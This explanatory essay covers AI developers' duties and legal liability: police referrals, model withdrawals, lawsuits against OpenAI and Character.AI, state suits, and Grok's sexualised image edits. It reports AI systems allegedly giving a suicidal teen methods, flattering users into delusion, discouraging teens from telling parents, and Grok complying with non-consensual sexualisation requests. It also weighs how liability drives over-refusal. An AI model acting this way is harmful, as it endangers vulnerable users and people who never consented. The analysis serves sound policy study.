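Few figures are available so far. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers can't tell whether referrals rose or fell. They also can't tell how many of the people referred were dangerous.

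Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' conversations or files 146 times in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about users more often than governments request user content, though one request may cover several people.

A referral can have serious consequences for a user. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that in October 2026 a Florida woman was facing a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

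#### Whom to tell

A developer should tell the police when a trained person has read the conversation in context and believes that the user may soon seriously injure someone else. If the user has named a victim, the police need that name, as the Tarasoff case shows.

When a user seems at risk of suicide, it is usually better to first tell a friend whom the user chose in advance than to send the police, because armed officers at the door can frighten or endanger someone in a crisis. A parent may be the right person to tell if the user is a teenager, unless the parent is the danger. Calling emergency services makes sense when an attempt seems to be under way and nobody closer can help.

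Many worrying conversations fall short of either case. Constantin reported that in October 2026 OpenAI announced an intermediate measure for chats about violence. ChatGPT would be able to end a chat in which the user showed signs of fixating on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account after several such chats. This keeps the matter between the company and the user, but it may cut off someone who was talking about violence to calm down.

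Users should know all this before they confide in the system. A therapist explains the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, and a chat system could do the same in two sentences.

### When withdrawal hurts people

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, after lawsuits by families and questions from regulators. Until then it limited their chat to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. Under-18s could still use its characters to make stories and videos. The company apologised to its teenage users, some of whom wrote online that they were losing a friend.

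The gradual end gave minors time to say goodbye, but if open-ended chat was dangerous for them, the company exposed them to it for almost another month. It might have been better to stop romantic and violent role-play at once, phase out ordinary conversation more slowly, and offer a human counsellor to the heaviest users.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more abruptly, removing it from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested that the new model was cold, and some described the loss as a bereavement. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and Altman acknowledged that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

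In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could be several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions against the decision.

Attached users' distress was real, but it is not a conclusive reason to keep a model. Moore and colleagues studied logs of delusional conversations, and most of the messages they could trace to a particular model came from GPT-4o. Strong attachment to a model that flatters people may itself be a sign of harm. Nobody appears to have tested whether a sudden or a gradual ending is better for attached users. Meanwhile, a developer could at least give notice, let people export their conversations, and watch for distress in the first weeks after the change.

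### When to pull a system

These costs have to be weighed against the harm that would continue. A developer should withdraw a system, or the feature at fault, without waiting for a full investigation if:

- it is causing or contributing to grave harm, and no tested fix could stop this within hours
- staff can't tell how far a serious fault has spread, for example because the monitoring has failed
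- a first fix has not worked
- it seriously harms people who never chose to use it, since no warning to users can protect them.

Smaller faults usually justify a restriction or a rollback. Before a rollback, the developer should check that the earlier version isn't more dangerous in some other way, since it may lack a recently added filter. Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025 was sensible because the previous version had been in use without the new version's problem.

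Someone with the power to switch a feature off should be on duty at all times, and should not need permission from managers whose sales targets depend on it. The company should also write down the conditions for switching the feature back on. Otherwise, it may do so just because customers complain.

None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights, because they can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer. The developer cannot switch those copies off remotely, and changing the licence will stop only people who obey it.

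The developer also can't see what the downloaded model is doing. Meta could count bad replies on BlenderBot 3's website, but not on the computers of people who had downloaded the weights. BlenderBot 3's main safety filter was a separate classifier, which anyone running the model themselves could leave out. Meta later trained BlenderBot 3x itself to give safer replies. That training is harder to remove than a separate filter, but further training can still undo it. If a serious fault turns up later, the developer can warn only the people it knows have the model, so it should ask for contact details before the download.

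## Who is held responsible when a release causes harm

Correcting or withdrawing a system doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. They can sue the developer, and a government can sue on the public's behalf.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after the trip. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

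Moffatt's claim rested on one wrong answer, a ticket he bought because of it and a receipt. Claims against the developers of open-ended systems are usually much harder to prove. Courts have decided few of them, so most of what follows is allegation.

### Four legal routes

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What is difficult with a chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The company misled reasonable customers about something important, or treated them unfairly | Showing that a broad claim such as "safe" is false |
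| Product liability | The system is a product, its design or warnings were defective, and the defect caused an injury | Showing that a conversation is a product and that a safer design was feasible |
| Negligence | The developer owed the injured person a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm | Showing a duty to people whom a user attacks, and showing causation |
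| Privacy and platform law | The company misused personal data, or broke a rule for online services | Fitting the system into a law written for websites or social networks |

Consumer protection law gives governments a big advantage. In Florida, an act is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, so the state can win a deception claim without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Causation is very hard to prove, as the evidence on long conversations showed. An unfairness claim requires more, including a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the benefits don't outweigh.

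In product liability cases, courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, whether its risks outweighed its benefits, or whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. US states combine these tests differently. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological injury as damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products sold after that date.

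In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a forum isn't liable for most of its users' posts. A chat system writes its own replies, so the protection probably doesn't cover them, though a company could argue that the user's prompt or the training text supplied the content.

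Warning users that a chatbot can be wrong may help its developer in court, even if the warning does little to help users. In 2023 ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the American radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The Georgia judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the claim.

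### The families who sued first

In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and that the company had designed them to make children dependent. Her claims included negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

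The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

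Conway's ruling was a setback for developers, but it did not establish that Character.AI had caused the boy's death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide that question. Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle with several other families. They did not publish the terms.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and offered to draft his suicide note. They said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that no one had intervened even though OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that the boy had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken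 the terms of use. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

Both sides' counts could be accurate. A system that gives a helpline number 100 times and a method once has still given a suicidal person a method, so the number of good replies doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. The flagged messages are stronger evidence for the parents on whether OpenAI could have known about the danger.

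Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal campaign group, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Ten US states had sued OpenAI by late October 2026. Florida was the first. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, and Texas followed on 23 October.

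| | Florida | Eight states | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 1 June 2026, in state court | 14 October 2026, in eight state courts | 23 October 2026, in state court |
| Main legal basis | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | Consumer protection | Consumer protection and a state law on children's online safety |
| Money sought | Damages, and up to $10,000 per wilful violation | Reportedly up to $50,000 per violation | $10,000 per violation |
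| Orders sought | Accurate warnings and parental consent for data from under-13s; later, a ban on minors and limits on new models | Safeguards, deletion of user data and limits on self-improving models | A ban on minors, and outside approval of new models |
| Latest reported step | Request for a temporary injunction, 28 September | Filing | Filing |

#### What Florida alleges

The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office has ten counts, and nine of them name Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI. Its allegations fall into three groups.

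Florida says OpenAI could foresee the harm because the company warned in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". Florida also cites OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment as evidence. Altman said in an April 2025 interview that the way to build safe systems was to deploy them "while the stakes are relatively low", but Florida replies that the stakes were never low.

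The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day. It says this left one week for safety checks that should have taken months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

Florida's marketing claims against OpenAI concern the gap between the company's advertisements and its warnings. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm, fixing cars and managing people's health, and Altman compared GPT-5 to a team of PhD-level experts. Florida says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The state also challenges OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

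The complaint is strongest on that last point, because a court can compare a specific promise with how the product behaved. It is weaker where it argues that people could not avoid the danger because OpenAI made "no effort" to warn them. ChatGPT has carried some warning since launch, though Florida can argue that parents wouldn't learn of a risk of suicide from a general warning about mistakes.

Much of the evidence comes from news articles and from other people's lawsuits, which OpenAI will have a chance to challenge. The complaint also contains at least one apparent error. It says the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed nine people, but police put the number at eight.

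In one count, Florida argues that OpenAI broke a federal privacy law and that doing so is also unfair under state law. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before knowingly collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI collects data from people before they open an account. It will be difficult to prove that OpenAI actually knew particular users were children.

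The penalty OpenAI could face depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The maximum penalty would be $10 billion if a court counted a million users as a million wilful violations, but only a few million dollars if it instead counted a few hundred misleading advertisements.

A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would bind OpenAI before any trial. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the motion, Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and to the way it prolongs conversations.

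Florida argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". The argument is clever but not quite fair, because a company can support an industry-wide slowdown without agreeing to slow down alone. Florida also opened a separate criminal investigation in April 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*.

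#### The eight states and Texas

Eight states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They say these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing it tested ChatGPT adequately. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it.

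OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Later improvements could make a court less willing to order changes, though they wouldn't excuse earlier deception.

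The states are following a method that worked against Meta. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge later ordered a further $567 million in relief, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). New Mexico had one advantage over the states suing OpenAI, because Meta mostly hosted what other people wrote, which made its own conduct easier to separate from the content.

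Some of the orders the eight states are seeking have little to do with misleading advertisements. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want OpenAI to delete user data and restrict its testing of advanced models. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. A judge can tell whether an advertisement is accurate much more easily than whether a model is aligned with human values.

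Texas accuses OpenAI and Altman of deceiving customers and breaking the state's Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an allegation that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". Texas is asking for independent safety reviews and $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). A court-appointed evaluator would have to approve OpenAI's new models. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

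Politics may have influenced the choice of target. Klibanoff (2026) points out in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action over Musk's chatbot, Grok. Seven of the eight October suits came from Republican attorneys general. Possible political motives are a reason to want courts to judge every company by the same standard, but they don't make the allegations false. New York is leading a 42-state investigation of OpenAI.

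### When a user attacks somebody else

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Victims and their families have also sued, alleging that OpenAI was negligent and aided and abetted the attacker. OpenAI had banned her account eight months before the shooting without telling the police.

On 7 December OpenAI asked US federal courts to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI argued it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. In the Tarasoff case, that duty arose from the relationship between therapist and patient, and the patient had threatened an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and it accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

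The refusals help OpenAI rebut the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but they may weaken its defense on whether it should have warned someone. The 1,800 refused requests gave the company many warning signs, and its staff had reviewed the account, which would have met the criteria OpenAI later adopted for telling the police. Those criteria show that a different rule was workable, but they don't prove negligence, because the law judges a company by what was reasonable at the time.

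A few days before OpenAI's motion, a federal judge refused to seal the attacker's conversations in full and allowed only narrow redactions. The public may therefore be able to check both sides' quotations, but the attacker's private words are now evidence, which few users would expect.

OpenAI makes a somewhat different argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI could not have known, the case for a duty to warn is weaker than in Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read some of the conversations. The claim that ChatGPT helped with the planning would be unaffected, because a product can be defective even if no one at the company saw it fail.

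### Grok and people who never used it

Many of the people harmed by Grok, unlike the users in most of these cases, had not chosen to open a chat system. In late December 2025, X, the social network that carries Grok, made it easier for users to have the chatbot edit pictures posted there. People replied to photographs of women and asked Grok to show the women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often did so and posted the edited pictures, including some of children, publicly under the originals.

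The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and 101 images appeared to show children.

The sample was large enough to make chance a minor problem for the main figure. For the images of children, the usual 95% margin is roughly

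$$\pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{101} \approx \pm 20$$

so the estimate could reasonably be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters much more. The group counted realistic images of people in swimwear or underwear, and it did not examine users' requests. The 3 million therefore includes pictures of invented people and of people who had asked for the edit, and doesn't tell us how many people were harmed. *The New York Times* made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. On either figure, Grok made an old form of abuse possible on an enormous scale.

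On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could use it, but anyone who paid still could. Five days later X said it would stop everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. But in tests that Reuters published in February, reporters asked Grok to sexualise photographs and told it that the people in them had not consented. It still complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

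The fault was foreseeable. "Nudify" apps had existed for years, and an hour of red teaming with photographs of consenting staff would probably have revealed the fault. Sexualising someone's photograph without consent is wrong whatever the user's tastes, so the usual difficulty of differing values hardly arises.

Regulators investigated under several kinds of law:

- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The UK's data protection regulator opened another in February.
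- The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Its questions included whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before releasing them.
- Canada's privacy commissioner extended an existing investigation of X to ask whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal information for such images.

Canada's privacy-law approach fits this harm particularly well. Consumer law offers little help to a woman whose photograph Grok alters, because she has bought nothing and may never have read xAI's marketing. Under privacy law, the first question is whether the company had permission to use her picture.

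The British MP Jess Asato has also made a legal claim over Grok's images, and New Mexico has sued. In January 2026 the American writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had produced sexualised images of her, including one based on a photograph from when she was 14. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any case there. However the courts rule on those terms, a developer that sues someone who alleges this kind of abuse will probably discourage others from coming forward.

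### Whether to blame the user, the developer or both

Musk said during the Grok episode that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. OpenAI has similarly pointed to its users' violations of its terms. Holding users responsible is sound in principle, because a man who asks for a naked picture of his colleague intends to humiliate her, while the developer may only have been careless.

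But one person's guilt doesn't cancel another's. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on a front door can be negligent even though the burglar is the one who stole. Courts usually say that a later crime relieves a careless party of responsibility only if the crime was unforeseeable, and many US states let a jury divide the damages. If a victim's losses came to $1 million and a jury put 80% of the blame on the user and 20% on the developer, the developer might owe $200,000. (In some states it could owe the whole sum if the user couldn't pay.)

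The developer also has more power than users do to prevent future cases. Changing Grok's image filter would have stopped hundreds of thousands of pictures at once, while punishing one user stops only that person and perhaps deters a few more.

The argument for blaming the user is weakest when the user is the victim. A suicidal 16-year-old breaks OpenAI's rules by discussing self-harm, but the safeguards are meant to protect people like him. The user deserves most of the blame when he deliberately works around strong safeguards to hurt someone else, but the developer deserves more of it if a plain request is enough to get harmful help.

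### Whether a chat system's output is protected speech

Developers also argue that the First Amendment limits what courts can punish. Platformer expects OpenAI to use this defence against the states. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has already had to respond to this defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

American courts have long protected people who publish dangerous information. In 1991 a federal appeals court considered a case about *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two readers had needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms, allegedly because they relied on the book's descriptions. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The opposite ruling might have deterred publishers from printing books about mushrooms.

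The protection has limits. In 1997 another appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, after a murderer had followed it. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book.

People ask a chat system for information, as they would consult the encyclopedia, and they have a right to receive information even if no human wrote it. Developers also decide what their models should and shouldn't say, much as an editor does. But nobody at OpenAI chose the words that a particular user read. Unlike a book, a chat system can also respond to a user's despair, remember it the next day and suggest another topic to keep the conversation going.

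It therefore makes sense to separate the ideas in a reply from the design of the product, as Judge Conway did. A court could hold a company responsible for having no age check or for ignoring repeated warnings, without ruling that any opinion is unlawful. The line is less clear for sycophancy. Flattery results from training, but banning it would still regulate what the system writes.

The states' consumer-protection claims largely avoid this dispute. OpenAI's statements to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are the company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising. Florida's request about first-person language is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would have a court dictate the wording of replies.

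### Whether a duty of care would make systems safer

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. American judges sometimes explain "reasonable" with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is reasonable if its burden $B$ is less than the probability of the harm $P$ multiplied by the loss $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a filter would cost a developer $3 million a year and would prevent one death a year. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the developer should add the filter. But if the filter also blocks a million useful answers a year, each worth $20 to the person who wanted it, the full burden is $23 million. That exceeds the $13 million benefit, so the developer should look for a better filter.

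A developer that never has to pay for harm saves nothing by adding a filter that costs it $3 million, so it will leave the filter out and protect people too little. If it must pay $13 million for the death the filter would prevent, but nothing for the answers users lose, it will add the filter regardless of what those answers are worth. Liability designed this badly makes the company refuse too much.

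Courts can, in principle, consider the answers people lose when a chat system is made more cautious. But a jury sees the grieving parents and not the many people who were refused an answer, so developers have reason to be overcautious. Something similar happened in 2018, when Congress made websites liable for promoting or facilitating prostitution. Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section within days, although most of the ads were lawful.

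There is also some evidence that legal pressure makes companies safer. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine family sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors after lawsuits. Both companies may have already planned these changes, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused them. Later tests of the alerts showed that the parental controls did not always work.

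Liability could also discourage companies from disclosing risks. Florida quoted OpenAI's own technical report against it, and a lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. Failure-to-warn claims encourage disclosure by penalizing silence about known dangers, but they give a company little reason to look for unknown ones. A legislature could address this by requiring tests and letting a company use a thorough, published test as evidence that it took care.

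The strongest case is for a narrow duty to take reasonable care to prevent severe, plainly foreseeable harms, such as giving a suicidal user a method or making a nude image from a real person's photograph. This duty would not require perfection, and it would block few useful answers. A general duty to prevent any harm that might follow from a conversation would threaten advice about drugs, sex and medicine, which some people can't easily get anywhere else.

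### Laws written for chatbots

Some legislatures have written new rules instead of relying on courts to extend old ones. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That probably includes some general assistants, though not customer-service bots. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

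| | California, SB 243 | New York | China, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | At the start, and at least every three hours | Prominently, with a reminder after two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting danger and referring users | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
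| Minors | Break reminders every three hours, and measures against sexual content | No separate regime | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Regulators can order changes or suspend the service |

California's law lets injured people sue whether or not a conversation counts as a product. A family would still have to show that a violation caused an injury, but it could point to a specific duty, such as publishing a suicide protocol. From July 2027 companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report how many they missed, which would be more useful to parents.

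The Chinese draft goes furthest in protecting users from dependence. It would forbid providers from designing services to replace users' social relationships, and would require a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. Having staff take over conversations could save lives, but they would have to read people's most private conversations, in a country where the government can demand access to them. The draft also contains content rules, so a company that wanted to copy its safety duties would need to work out which ones serve users rather than the state.

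More chatbot statutes followed in October 2026, so a developer planning a release needs to check the law wherever it will have users.

#### Whether the law requires consultation

None of the California, New York or draft Chinese rules described here requires a developer to consult affected communities, such as teachers or teenagers, before release. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which concerns disclosure, does not require it either.

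European data protection law comes closest to requiring developers to consult the people a release could affect. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights. It must also, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they launch functions likely to have a critical impact. Its preamble, which isn't binding, suggests involving groups that the service could affect.

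The words "where appropriate" leave the company a lot of room to decide that consultation isn't needed. The duty also covers only people whose data the company uses, so a woman whose photographs Grok could edit would have a reasonable claim to be heard before the launch, but a teacher who has to mark essays written with ChatGPT usually would not.
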